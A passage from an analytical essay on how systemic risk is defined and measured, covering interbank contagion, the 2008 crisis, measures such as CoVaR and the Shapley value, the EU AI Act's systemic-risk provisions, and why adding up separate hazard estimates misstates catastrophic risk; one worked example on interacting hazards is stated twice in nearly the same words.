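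Furfine presents these figures as a lower bound. The loans he could trace made up about 14 percent of the exposures that American commercial banks reported, although that total also includes loans with collateral and some claims on other kinds of borrower. Kaufman and Scott report that adding other interbank exposures made little difference. Even if the two largest borrowers failed together, more than 15 other banks would fail only if lenders lost over 65 percent of their exposure to the failed banks.

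Their historical case is Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States when it failed in 1984. Nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits there or had lent it money. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, protected every creditor, but staff of a congressional committee calculated what would have happened otherwise. If creditors had lost 60 cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, 27 banks would have become insolvent and another 56 would have lost at least half their capital. At 10 cents on the dollar, no bank would have failed. However, Furfine notes that 65 institutions had uninsured deposits at Continental worth more than their equity.

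These calculations are good evidence that direct losses alone would seldom have brought down many American banks in 1984 or 1998. But they assume that nobody reacts to the first failure. In the Continental exercise, depositors do not withdraw their money from the 56 badly weakened banks. In Furfine's, no bank stops lending when the largest borrower fails. Furfine recognises that markets could still stop working, and that uncertainty about who owes what might make this more likely.

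Banks in other countries lend more to one another. Upper (2007), in *Using counterfactual simulations to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, reviewed similar simulations and concluded that chains of failures were unlikely, but that in the worst cases for Belgium, Italy and the United Kingdom, banks holding 16 to 20 percent of the system's assets failed. He also cites work on Austria, which found that the correlation between banks' fortunes mattered more than the loans between them, and that ignoring it seriously underestimates the probability of a systemic crisis.

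### The failures of 1930–33

The Great Depression is the obvious counterexample to the view that banking systems are robust. Kaufman and Scott address it by giving the share of American banks that failed each year and the share of all deposits those banks held.

| Year | Banks that failed | Deposits in the failed banks |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 6% | 2% |
| 1931 | 11% | 1% |
| 1932 | 8% | 2% |
| 1933 | 28% | 12% |

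Most of the failed banks were small and had only one office. Kaufman and Scott attribute their failure mainly to bad local business conditions, and cite studies of the Chicago panic of June 1932 in which depositors could still tell solvent banks from insolvent ones. They also cite a survey of 2,955 national bank failures between 1865 and 1936, in which runs or loss of public confidence made up less than 5 percent of the 4,449 causes listed. On this evidence, runs mostly closed banks that were already insolvent.

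This reading has two difficulties. First, Kaufman and Scott concede that depositors withdrew so much cash that total deposits and lending fell, which made the slump worse. Second, Kaufman's own 1996 article went further. Following the monetary historians Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, he wrote that nearly all banks tried to sell assets at once, and that the fire-sale losses led to the largest number of bank failures in American history. If so, many banks failed partly because of what other banks were doing.

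The other difficulty is the word "solvent". A bank is solvent if its assets are worth more than its debts, but in a depression the value of those assets depends on how many other banks are selling. A bank that would have survived at the prices of a normal year may be insolvent at those of 1933. An examiner who values its loans at the lower prices will record that an insolvent bank failed, and the evidence will seem to show that solvent banks were safe. Kaufman and Scott admit that the line between solvent and insolvent banks is not always clear, but their conclusion depends heavily on it.

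### The case against regulation

Kaufman and Scott found little evidence of contagion to solvent banks, so they asked what harm the fear of it had done. Deposit insurance stopped most runs, but it also left depositors little reason to care how their bank behaved. Banks could then take more risk with less capital, a problem economists call moral hazard. Runs had also forced regulators to close failing banks quickly. Without runs, officials could put off the embarrassment of closing banks, and the losses grew.

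Their main example is the savings-and-loan industry, whose lenders specialised in home loans. In 1983 its debts exceeded its assets by about $25 billion. By 1995, after years of delay, the cost to taxpayers was about $160 billion. Congress had also required these lenders to put most of their money into local, long-term housing loans, so the law gave them all the same exposure. The Federal Reserve also guaranteed payments between banks without charge until 1994, so a bank had little reason to check whether the bank paying it was sound.

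Kaufman's 1996 article supports the argument with failure rates. About 0.91 percent of banks failed in an average year between 1870 and 1913, before the Federal Reserve existed, compared with 1.09 percent between 1914 and 1994. The rate for other firms fell over the same period, from 1.01 to 0.65 percent. The savings-and-loan losses are better evidence than this comparison, because the later period includes 1930–33, when there was no federal deposit insurance and when, by Kaufman's own account, the Federal Reserve failed because it did too little.

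Kaufman and Scott wanted regulators to close failing banks before the losses mounted, publish more about the condition of banks and give depositors quick access to their money. They approved of a 1991 law that told the FDIC to resolve failed banks as cheaply as it could. The law allowed an exception for systemic risk, but only with the consent of the Treasury secretary and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board. Kaufman and Scott thought officials were unlikely to protect every creditor of large banks as often as in the past.

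### The definition and the crisis of 2008

Five years later Lehman Brothers, the fourth-largest American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy with more than $600 billion of assets. The next day, 16 September 2008, a money market fund called the Reserve Primary Fund announced that its shares had fallen below a dollar. Money market funds take cash from savers and companies, lend it for short periods and aim to return a dollar for each dollar invested. Lehman's debt made up only about 1 percent of the fund's assets. Within days investors pulled roughly $300 billion out of funds of the same type, including some that had lent Lehman nothing. Those funds had been large buyers of commercial paper, the short-term debt that companies use to pay wages and suppliers, and they stopped buying. The Treasury guaranteed the funds on 19 September.

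All three of Kaufman and Scott's mechanisms were at work in 2008. The underlying macroshock was the fall in American house prices, which hurt institutions across the world because so many held mortgage-backed securities. The loss that Lehman caused at the Reserve Primary Fund started a chain reaction, but the chain was short, and investors' reassessment of everything that looked similar did much more damage. Taylor (2010), in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, points out that no major payment, clearing or settlement system failed. The crisis supported Kaufman and Scott's claim that common shocks cause trouble more often than chain reactions do.

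The 2008 crisis gave much less support to their belief that investors quickly sort sound banks from unsound ones. In earlier episodes, they wrote, the shares of unaffected banks had recovered within a day or two. In 2008 the sorting took months, because even the banks could not tell who held the bad securities or what those securities were worth. Officials also used the systemic-risk exception, which was supposed to be rare. The chain-reaction simulations had covered commercial banks, but the crisis spread through an investment bank, money market funds and the insurer AIG. This raises the question of where the banking system ends.

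People who lived through the events disagree about why Lehman's failure did so much harm. Harvey Miller, Lehman's bankruptcy lawyer, told Congress that governments needed the power to prevent such failures. Peter Wallison, a critic of financial regulation, told a congressional panel that Lehman's collapse showed that the systemic risks were small, even in a panic. Taylor blames the government's unpredictability. In March 2008 it had rescued the creditors of Bear Stearns, another investment bank, so many investors guessed that it would rescue Lehman's too. He thinks the confused launch of the $700 billion bank rescue plan was a more likely cause of the panic than the bankruptcy.

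Taylor's account fits Kaufman and Scott's warning about moral hazard, because creditors who expect a rescue take less care. The run on money market funds does not fit that warning well. The funds had no federal insurance before 19 September, so their investors had good reason to check how the money was invested, yet they ran from good and bad funds alike. A defender of market discipline could answer that these investors had also come to expect a rescue. No one can observe how September 2008 would have gone without the earlier rescue, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

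### Why safe banks can make an unsafe system

Before 2008, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank had enough capital for its own risks. According to Kaufman and Scott, the main international standard required banks to hold capital in proportion to the riskiness of their assets. A rule like this can protect any one bank but endanger all of them when they follow it together.

Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and $95 of debts, and so $5 of capital. A rule requires its capital to be at least 5 percent of its assets. If the price of its assets falls by 1 percent, it has $99 of assets and $4 of capital, which is about 4 percent. The quickest way to satisfy the rule is to sell $19 of assets to repay debt, which leaves $80 of assets and $4 of capital. If only one bank does this, it becomes safer without noticeably affecting anyone else.

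Now suppose that every bank holds the same assets and sells at the same time, and that each round of selling lowers the price by another 1 percent. The remaining $80 of assets loses $0.80, so capital falls to $3.20 and the bank has to sell assets again, down to $64. After the next round it has $2.56 of capital, and after another $2.05. The first 1 percent fall in price has led to each bank losing nearly 60 percent of its capital, although every bank obeyed the rule. In real markets, other buyers may stop the fall early, but there may be few of them in a panic.

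Starting with more capital makes a bank safer whatever the other banks do, and it makes them safer too. A bank that starts with $10 of capital instead of $5 can take the first fall without selling anything, and it can also survive larger losses on its loans to other banks. Selling assets, by contrast, protects a bank only if the others are not selling. Beale and colleagues showed that diversification has the same weakness.

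This is why regulators now distinguish macroprudential rules, which are meant to keep the whole financial system stable, from rules meant to keep individual banks sound. One macroprudential rule raises capital requirements during booms and relaxes them in slumps, so that banks do not all have to sell assets when prices are lowest. Zigrand makes the same distinction in theory. He defines systemic risk to include both the danger that a system will stop working and the danger that the system itself creates. Aggregate risk, he says, is often just the sum of separate risks, which leaves out the feedback that turns a small fall in price into a large one.

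### Measuring a bank's share of the risk

Regulators who want to restrain the banks that endanger the system need to know which ones they are, and Taylor complained in 2010 that nobody could tell them. Economists disagree about how best to measure inflation, he wrote, but they disagree far more about systemic risk. He wanted a definition that would tell an official, before a rescue, whether a particular firm's failure would do serious economic damage. Without one, any firm in trouble could claim that it posed a systemic risk and ask for public money. The International Monetary Fund and two other international bodies had just conceded that such assessments would need "a high degree of judgment". Taylor concluded that governments should shelve reforms that depended on naming systemically important firms in advance. Dwyer (2010), at the Atlanta Fed, thought Kaufman and Scott's definition was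 probably the best published so far, but found the word "breakdown" too vague to settle whether particular events of 2007–08 had put the system at risk.

The economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier were already working on the problem, and they proposed a measure called CoVaR. It builds on value at risk, a figure banks use for themselves, which is the loss a bank expects to exceed only rarely, say in one week out of twenty. CoVaR is the value at risk of the whole financial system, given that one chosen bank is in distress. If the system's value at risk is $10 billion in weeks when Bank A is doing normally and $40 billion in weeks when Bank A is in serious trouble, Bank A's score is the difference, $30 billion.

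CoVaR measures association, so it cannot show whether Bank A causes the system's losses or suffers at the same time. A small bank whose failure would hurt nobody may score highly because it holds the same mortgages as the large ones. CoVaR is therefore useful to a supervisor who worries about many banks making the same bet, but not to an official deciding whether to rescue one of them. Taylor doubted that CoVaR could guide a rescue decision without better data on who owes what to whom. The scores also do not add up to the system's total risk, because when two banks suffer in the same crash, each bank's score counts the whole crash.

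Nikola Tarashev, Claudio Borio and Kostas Tsatsaronis, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, wanted the banks' shares of systemic risk to add up to the total. They used the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains of a joint project among its participants. A bank's share is the amount by which total risk rises when it joins the system, averaged over every possible order in which the banks could join.

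In a simple example, banks A and B hold the same mortgages and each lose $10 billion in the same bad year, which comes once in twenty years. Bank C lends to farmers and loses $10 billion in a different bad year, just as rare. If risk is measured as the average loss in the worst one year out of twenty, each bank alone has a risk of $10 billion. A and B together have a risk of $20 billion, but A and C together have only $10 billion, because their bad years never coincide. All three together have $20 billion. The table shows how much each bank adds, in billions of dollars.

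| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 8.33 | 8.33 | 3.33 |

The averages add up to $20 billion, the risk of the system. The three separate risks add up to $30 billion, which would be the system's risk only if all three banks had the same bad year. If their bad years were all different, the system's risk would be $10 billion. Tarashev and his colleagues applied the method to models of banking systems and found that a bank's share of the risk grows more than proportionally with its size.

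Chen Chen, Garud Iyengar and Ciamac Moallemi proved a general result of this kind in *An Axiomatic Approach to Systemic Risk* (2013). Picture a table with a row for each bank and a column for each possible future, and in each cell the bank's loss in that future. A measure of systemic risk turns the whole table into one number. They required it to meet a few conditions. Larger losses must never reduce the risk, doubling every loss must double it, and blending two systems must not produce more risk than the average of the two. If one system is at least as badly off as another in every possible future, it must also be at least as risky overall. They then showed that every measure meeting these conditions, together with a convention about units, has the form

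ρ(X) = ρ₀(Λ(x₁), Λ(x₂), …, Λ(xₙ))

Here X is the table and x₁ to xₙ are its columns. The function Λ combines the losses of all the banks within one possible future, and ρ₀ then measures the risk of the resulting row of totals, as it would for a single firm. In the example, Λ is addition, the totals are $20 billion in one bad year and $10 billion in the other, and ρ₀ picks the larger total. The analyst has to combine the banks within each future before accounting for how likely the futures are, because summarising each bank's row first discards the information about which losses coincide.

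Besides adding, Λ can model defaults spreading from bank to bank, so that the total for each future includes the damage from a chain reaction. The doubling condition is more restrictive, because it excludes any measure in which harm grows with the square of the total loss.

Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi also showed that the total can be divided among the banks by pricing the risk that each one imposes on the rest. Their method charges each bank for its losses in the futures that determine the total. In the example, the future that determines the total is the year in which A and B fail, so A and B are charged $10 billion each and C is charged nothing, whereas C's share under the Shapley value was $3.33 billion. Both divisions add up to $20 billion. It is debatable which is fairer to C, but both require modelling all three banks together.

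Supervisors have not adopted any of these measures for setting capital requirements. The Basel Committee, which coordinates bank supervision internationally, scores large banks on five equally weighted criteria: their size, their links with other financial firms, their cross-border business, their complexity and how hard it would be to replace their services. The Financial Stability Board relied on these scores for its 2025 list of 29 banks that must hold extra capital. Researchers still calculate CoVaR and related measures from market prices, mostly for monitoring.

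The scores are closer to the list of firms that Taylor feared than to the test he wanted. In March 2023 American officials invoked the systemic-risk exception to protect all the depositors of Silicon Valley Bank, which was not on the list. A week later Credit Suisse, which was, needed a state-backed takeover by UBS. Silicon Valley Bank was small by the Basel Committee's standards, but many other American banks had also lost money on long-term bonds and relied on deposits above the insurance limit. A score based on a bank's own size and connections does not measure how many other banks share its weaknesses.

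## Which system, and what counts as its breakdown

Kaufman and Scott had banks in mind, but their definition could describe the collapse of a power grid or a food supply equally well. In 2003, the year their article appeared, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a report on systemic risks that left out financial markets.

### Definitions beyond banking

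The OECD's *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* (2003) defines a systemic risk as one that "affects the systems on which society depends", such as health, transport and telecommunications. A car crash is not a systemic risk, because it harms the people involved while society carries on. According to the essay in Limn, severe storms, mad cow disease, blackouts and the attacks of 11 September 2001 prompted the OECD's work. The essay also traces the influence of the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who argued that modern societies face dangers that threaten everybody.

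"Affects" is weaker than "breakdown", and the OECD's evidence reflects this. The OECD organised its report around five groups of hazards: natural disasters, technological accidents, infectious diseases, terrorism and food safety. To show that the risks were growing, it relied largely on counts of disasters. Natural disasters had killed about 79,000 people a year over the previous decade, and technological accidents about 8,000. The database behind these figures includes any event that killed at least 10 people, affected at least 100, or led a government to ask for foreign help or declare an emergency. A ferry accident that kills 10 people meets that standard even if every ferry company, port and hospital in the country keeps working.

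After the 2008 crash, G20 leaders gave the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) a narrower task, to provide guidance on which financial institutions, markets and instruments mattered to the whole system. Most G20 members had no formal definition of systemic importance. The resulting *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defines a systemic event as a disruption to the flow of financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and has the potential to seriously harm the real economy, meaning the production and purchase of ordinary goods and services.

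This wording specifies a system, its function and a threshold. A sharp rise in the cost of a financial service counts as a disruption, even if the service remains available. A fall in share prices that makes households poorer does not count, however much they cut their spending, unless it also disrupts a financial service, for example by weakening banks so much that they lend less. The IMF, BIS and FSB accept the impairment of part of the system as a sufficient cause, whereas Kaufman and Scott require the entire system to break down.

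Dirk Helbing, who studies complex systems at ETH Zurich, changed his definition over time. Helbing (2010) wrote of risks that can trigger unexpected large-scale changes in a system or threaten it on a large scale, without specifying how. Three years later, his *Globally networked risks and how to respond* made the mechanism part of the definition. It defined systemic risk as the risk of interdependent, cascading failures in a network of connected components, as opposed to statistically independent failures. The size of the network largely determines the possible damage. He called the risks "hyper-risks" when networks of different kinds, such as energy, food and finance, depend on one another. The OECD later moved in the same direction. Its *Systemic Thinking for Policy Making* cites Helbing and describes impacts that cascade through economic, social and ecological systems.

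Helbing's contrast leaves out common-cause failures, which are neither independent nor a cascade. A cascade can also stop early without bringing the system down, as in most of Furfine's calculations. Helbing's definition also covers cascades in systems that hardly anyone depends on. One of his examples is a dense crowd, in which small, unintended pushes add up to waves that knock people over and can kill them.

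### A dying animal, a bankrupt firm and a lit match

Renn, Lucas and colleagues (2017), in *Things are different today*, criticized most of these definitions. They objected that the OECD's definition leaves open how large an impact has to be, how many people make up a society, and how heavily those people must depend on a system before a risk to it counts. They also objected that the definition from the IMF, BIS and FSB leaves open what "serious" harm is and where the financial system ends.

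They objected that Kaufman and Scott's definition fits almost anything. When an animal's heart stops, its brain and other organs fail within minutes, so the whole system breaks down and its parts fail together. When a firm goes bankrupt, its sales, payroll and credit all stop at about the same time. Even a lit match fits, and Renn and colleagues wondered whether it was useful to speak of the systemic risk of a stone, a melody or a rainbow. The bankrupt firm is the most awkward case because economists had adopted the term "systemic risk" to distinguish the failure of one bank from the failure of the financial system.

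Renn and colleagues began their alternative with examples they expected most people to accept: the financial crisis, climate change and international tensions that could lead to a third world war. From these they drew four properties of systemic risks. The risks are global, and they are highly interconnected, with complex causes. They are non-linear, so a small change can have a large effect once the system passes a tipping point, which is often unknown in advance. They are also stochastic, so the same situation can lead to more than one future.

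They added an explanation of how such risks arise, with the 2008 crisis as the main example. In calm years, a few large-scale quantities, such as interest rates and inflation, describe the financial system well. Meanwhile, globalisation, private debt and inequality slowly changed the conditions in which the system operated, until it could go in several directions. The hurried dealings that ended in Lehman's bankruptcy then helped decide which one it took.

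This description fits the 2008 financial crisis, but it excludes unwanted cases almost entirely through the word "global." The other three properties also fit a patient with a severe infection, whose organs depend on one another, who may suddenly get much worse, and who may live or die. Requiring a global system also excludes the Iberian blackout and the savings-and-loan failures. Renn and colleagues accept that smaller events, such as industrial accidents, can have important similarities to global ones.

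Renn and colleagues' account also makes systemic risk depend on what people believe. Somebody faces a systemic risk if they believe that a catastrophic future is possible, meaning one they would not accept in exchange for any gain. Taken literally, this means that a banker who saw no danger in 2006 faced no systemic risk. Two people can also disagree about whether a risk is systemic because one would give up the world's coral reefs for faster economic growth and the other would not. Renn and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on values, but it leaves "catastrophic" as hard to apply as "serious".

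The table shows whether each definition covers three events.

| Definition | Iberian blackout, 2025 | Financial crisis, 2008 | Bankruptcy of one shoe factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Scott | Yes, if the system is the Iberian grid | Unclear, because "breakdown" is vague | Yes |
| OECD, 2003 | Yes | Outside the scope of its report | No |
| IMF, BIS and FSB | Only if it disrupted financial services | Yes | No |
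| Helbing, 2013 | Yes | Yes | Only if failures cascaded inside the firm |
| Renn and colleagues | No, because it was not global | Yes | No |

### Naming the system and its function

A simpler repair is to keep Kaufman and Scott's wording but require anyone who uses it to name the system, its function, and how great a loss counts as a breakdown. This resolves the problem of the match. A match's function is to burn, so a lit match is working and one that won't light is broken. A stone, a melody and a rainbow have no function to lose, so they can't break down in this sense.

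An animal or a firm can also break down, but this causes no confusion once we say which system we mean. A cow's death is the breakdown of the cow and a component failure in the herd. Engineers likewise use "structural failure" for both bookshelves and bridges, and specify which structure they mean.

The OECD's phrase indicates which systems deserve attention, which naming the system alone does not do. The two 2003 definitions therefore work better together. Combined, they define systemic risk as the risk that a system on which society depends stops performing its function.

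Whether a system has broken down can depend on which function it is judged by. The major payment systems kept working in 2008, so the financial system did not break down if its function is to make payments. It came much closer if its function includes lending to companies at a cost they can bear, because many companies lost the buyers of their short-term debt.

The American bank failures of 1933 show the opposite error. For about a week in March, the federal government closed every bank in the country, including the sound ones, and ordinary banking stopped. The banks that failed that year held a small share of all deposits, so someone who counted only those failures would see partial damage.

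A breakdown also has a duration. Schweitzer (2026), in *Resilience*, divides the history of a system into a fairly stable period, a rapid breakdown and a slow recovery, and treats the ability to recover as no less important than the ability to withstand the shock. Suppose one food system delivers nothing for sixteen hours, and another delivers 20 percent less than people need for ten years. The first loses two-thirds of a day's supply, which hardly matters. The second loses 730 days' supply and could starve millions of people, even though the failure is only partial. Sixteen hours would be far too long, however, for a hospital to go without its oxygen supply. The threshold for a breakdown therefore has to depend on what the system's users need, and it differs from one function to another.

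### Components that are systems themselves

Even when a system's function has been named, the same event can be a breakdown at one level and a component failure at the next. A bank is a system of branches, computers, loans and staff, but it is also a component of the banking sector, which is itself a component of the economy. In Schweitzer's network diagrams, a single point may represent a whole subsystem. Sebastian Poledna, writing in an OECD volume, warns against confusing systemic risk in finance with the risk that a single borrower defaults.

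Sometimes a loss at one level protects the level above. The disconnection of the Iberian grid in April 2025, for example, left the rest of the continental grid almost undisturbed. In 2008, according to Schweitzer, central banks were buying time to slow the breakdown, and the authorities accepted the failure of some smaller banks in exchange. Market economies depend on some failures, since a firm that nobody wants to buy from has to be able to close. Preventing every component failure therefore does not always make the system safer.

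People also confuse the levels because regulators can act only on components. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009), in *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, explain that supervisors need to design rules with the whole financial system in mind but apply them to one institution at a time. This makes it easy to treat systemic risk as a property of a single institution, like a debt, when it depends on what the other institutions are doing.

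The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines systemic risk largely by the properties of one component, the AI model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes Article 3(65) as tying systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models and to effects on the EU market that can spread through the products built on them. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The EU's Code of Practice (2025), which developers may sign to help show that they comply with the Act, names four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This is close to a list of hazards, and none of them identifies a system that might break down.

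Hacker and colleagues object that decades of research on finance looked for systemic risk in the interactions between institutions, not in the properties of any one of them. A threshold based on computation could miss a small model built into critical infrastructure and catch a large one that few organisations use. However, officials can apply it before anyone has been harmed. Other recent writers use the term "systemic risk" more loosely. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes events that may seriously damage social values, so growing polarisation on social media can qualify while every platform keeps running. Schweitzer applies the term to the shock itself, such as an earthquake that can affect an entire system. Disaster specialists would call that shock a hazard.

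### Where the global system ends

Defining a system means deciding what lies outside it. Arnscheidt and colleagues define the "global system" as the worldwide web of economic, social, political and cultural relations, including the people in it, the materials that move through it and the extraction of those materials from the Earth. They treat it as part of the wider Earth system and admit that the boundary is fuzzy. The atmosphere lies outside, for example, but people inside the system warm it by burning fuel, and the warming then exposes them to drought and storms. New viruses often come from wild animals, but people make contact with those animals more likely by clearing land.

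Schweitzer's distinction between exogenous and endogenous shocks offers a way to separate threats outside the global system from those inside it. An earthquake is exogenous because the state of the city it strikes has practically no influence on the chance of an earthquake. The failures that spread through an overloaded power grid are endogenous because the grid's condition affects how likely they are. By this test, asteroids and volcanic eruptions lie outside the global system, while nuclear war lies inside it because its probability depends on relations between governments. A pandemic is partly inside, since people influence both how often new infections reach them and how fast the infections spread.

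The choice of boundary affects what an analyst can calculate. If she draws it around trade and finance, war is an outside event with a fixed probability, say one in 200 a year, and she cannot represent a food shortage that makes war more likely. If she includes governments and armies, she can, but her model needs far more data, much of it on things that nobody has measured. A wide boundary is therefore better in principle, and a narrow one is safe only if what happens inside it has very little effect on the events left outside.

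### Failure of a service, collapse and extinction

Writers on threats to humanity use "breakdown" for three outcomes that differ greatly in scale: the failure of a global service, such as air travel, container shipping or international payments; societal collapse; and human extinction. Extinction implies societal collapse, and collapse implies the loss of most global services. But a global service can fail without societal collapse, and society can collapse without human extinction.

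In April 2020, governments' responses to Covid-19 stopped nearly all international passenger flights. This worldwide service failed for months, at great cost, but most places still had food, water and electricity. A worldwide loss of electricity for as long would be far more dangerous. Whether the failure of a service leads to collapse depends on how many other functions rely on it and how soon people can find a substitute.

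Collapse is much further from extinction than the word "collapse" suggests. If a collapse killed 99.9 percent of the more than eight billion people now alive, about eight million would survive, which is within the range of common estimates of the world's population before farming. People lived without banks, power grids or trade in grain for most of their history, so losing all three would not in itself end the species.

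Survivors of a modern collapse would face some disadvantages that early humans did not. Most would never have lived without industry, and the climate might be changing quickly. Small groups might also be unable to cooperate well enough to survive, even if they were large enough to avoid inbreeding. These are reasons to assign some probability to extinction after a collapse, but nobody has observed a worldwide collapse, so there is no record from which to estimate that probability.

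Humanity as a species and the global system contain nearly all the same people, but they are different systems with different functions. The species continues as long as some groups survive and have children, so it has enormous spare capacity. The global system has much less, because billions of people depend on the same few crops, fuels and shipping routes. When trade and finance fail, remote communities that grow their own food may be the least affected, because they rely less on the connections that spread the failure. A hazard such as a long worldwide winter could still reach them directly.

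Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a worldwide collapse this century is 5 percent, and that one such collapse in 50 would end in extinction. The chance of extinction by this route is then 0.1 percent. An analyst who treated collapse and extinction as the same event would put it at 5 percent, which is fifty times too high. Counting only the hazards that could kill everyone directly would leave this risk out.

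## Why separate hazard estimates do not add up to the risk of the whole

An analyst can find the chance of extinction through collapse by multiplying the chance of a collapse by the chance that a collapse ends in extinction. The obvious way to assess a list of threats to humanity is to do this for each hazard and add up the results, but the total can be wrong if the analyst confuses the hazard with the risk. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that researchers who compile lists of "global catastrophic risks" tend to make this mistake.

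### The usual sum

For hazards H₁ to Hₙ and a catastrophe C, the usual sum is

P(C) ≈ P(H₁) × P(C | H₁) + P(H₂) × P(C | H₂) + … + P(Hₙ) × P(C | Hₙ)

Here P(H₁) is the probability that hazard H₁ occurs in the period under study, and P(C | H₁) is the probability of catastrophe given that it occurs. Suppose a huge volcanic eruption has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this century and would cause a global catastrophe one time in ten. It then adds 1 in 10,000 to the total.

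The sum is a good approximation if the hazards are rare, do not interact, and can each cause the catastrophe alone. Rarity matters because the sum double-counts periods in which two hazards would each have caused a catastrophe. Six independent hazards that each carry a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe give a sum of 0.6 percent, close to the true risk of 0.5985 percent. Ten independent hazards that each carry a 20 percent chance give a sum of 200 percent, but the true risk is 89 percent.

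Two hazards interact if one changes how likely the other is or how much damage the other does. Other hazards do not change the probability of an asteroid impact, but they can increase the damage, for example by depleting the world's food stores before the asteroid arrives.

If some catastrophes need two hazards at once, an analyst who studies either hazard alone will correctly conclude that people would survive it. Adding the separate estimates therefore leaves out the risk of a catastrophe caused by both hazards together.

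When these conditions fail, P(C | H) becomes ambiguous. An analyst may take it to mean the probability of catastrophe if the hazard strikes a world in which nothing else has gone wrong, or the probability in the world as it is, where other things sometimes go wrong at the same time. These probabilities differ, and adding up estimates of either kind can give the wrong total.

### Two hazards that are worse together

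Suppose hazard A, a war that stops fertiliser exports, and hazard B, a run of bad harvests, each have a 0.1 probability of occurring. Either one alone causes a catastrophe with probability 0.01, and both together cause one with probability 0.5.

An analyst who assesses each hazard in isolation gets 0.1 × 0.01 for A and the same for B, a total of 0.002.

Suppose two independent hazards, A and B, each occur with probability 0.1. Either one alone causes catastrophe with probability 0.01, and both together cause it with probability 0.5. Adding the risks of each hazard in isolation gives 0.002. But both hazards occur with probability 0.01, and each occurs alone with probability 0.09, so the probability of catastrophe is 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.0068. This is more than three times the isolated total, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the 1% of cases in which both hazards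 occur.

Now suppose A makes B more likely, so that B occurs in 40 percent of the cases where A does, while B's overall probability stays at 0.1. Both then occur with probability 0.04, and each occurs alone with probability 0.06. The probability of catastrophe is 0.06 × 0.01 + 0.06 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.0212, more than ten times the total from assessing A and B in isolation.

Using the risk that actually follows each hazard does not fix this. When A makes B more likely, catastrophe follows A 20.6 percent of the time, because B often occurs too. Multiplying by A's probability gives 0.0206. The figure for B is the same, so the sum is 0.0412. This is nearly twice the true risk because catastrophes in which both hazards strike, which have a probability of 0.02, are counted under A and again under B.

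| Method | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Assess each hazard in isolation and add | 0.0020 |
| Include joint cases, with A and B independent | 0.0068 |
| Include joint cases, with A raising B's probability to 0.4 | 0.0212 |
| In that same world, add each hazard's real-world risk | 0.0412 |

When hazards are rare, the sum of their separate risks is close to the true risk if they are independent, but it can be far too low if one causes the other. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1. If they are independent, they almost never coincide, so the true risk is only about 2 percent higher than the isolated total. If B still occurs in 40 percent of the cases in which A does, the true risk is again more than ten times the isolated total.

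However, dependence between the hazards does not by itself make the sum wrong. If both hazards together caused a catastrophe with probability 0.02, twice the figure for either alone, the true risk would be 0.002 whether or not A made B more likely. The large errors in the table come from using 0.5 instead, which is an invented number. Applying the argument to real hazards therefore requires showing that they do more harm together than the sum of what they do separately.

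### Shares of blame above 100 percent

Removing hazard A would cut the risk of 0.0212 by 97 percent, because only B would be left and B would occur less often without A. Removing B instead would cut the risk by 95 percent, so the two reductions add up to 192 percent of the risk.

In epidemiology, the shares of a disease attributed to separate causes can add up to more than 100 percent. Rothman and Greenland (2005) show this in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who both smoke and drink, 12 in 100,000 develop the disease each year. The rate is 4 for those who only smoke and 3 for those who only drink. If the people who do both had never smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75 percent. By the same reasoning, drinking accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67 percent. Some cases needed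 both causes, so they count towards both shares. Rothman and Greenland point out that the sum of such shares has no upper limit.

In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work caused as much as 40 percent of cancers. Opponents added up the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and replied that much less than 40 percent was left for work. Rothman and Greenland reject this reply because a cancer caused by smoking may also have been caused by asbestos. An analyst who attributes 95 percent of catastrophic risk to one hazard would make the same mistake by concluding that all other hazards together can contribute to only the remaining 5 percent.

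Risk can be divided into shares that add up to 100 percent. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* describes a method that divides cases among combinations of causes instead of single causes. Dividing the risk in the example according to which hazards struck gives 3 percent to A alone, 3 percent to B alone and 94 percent to both together. The Shapley value, which economists use to divide risk among banks, would give about 51 percent to A and 49 percent to B. Both calculations require the joint probabilities.

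The benefits of preventing catastrophes also fail to add up, even when the catastrophes are independent. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2014) measures the benefit of preventing a catastrophe as the largest share of consumption that a society would permanently give up to eliminate the threat. Each catastrophe that remains possible makes the future poorer on average, so people who are sufficiently averse to risk will pay more to prevent any one of them. The shares they would pay for each separately might then add up to 110 percent of consumption, which is more than a society could give up.

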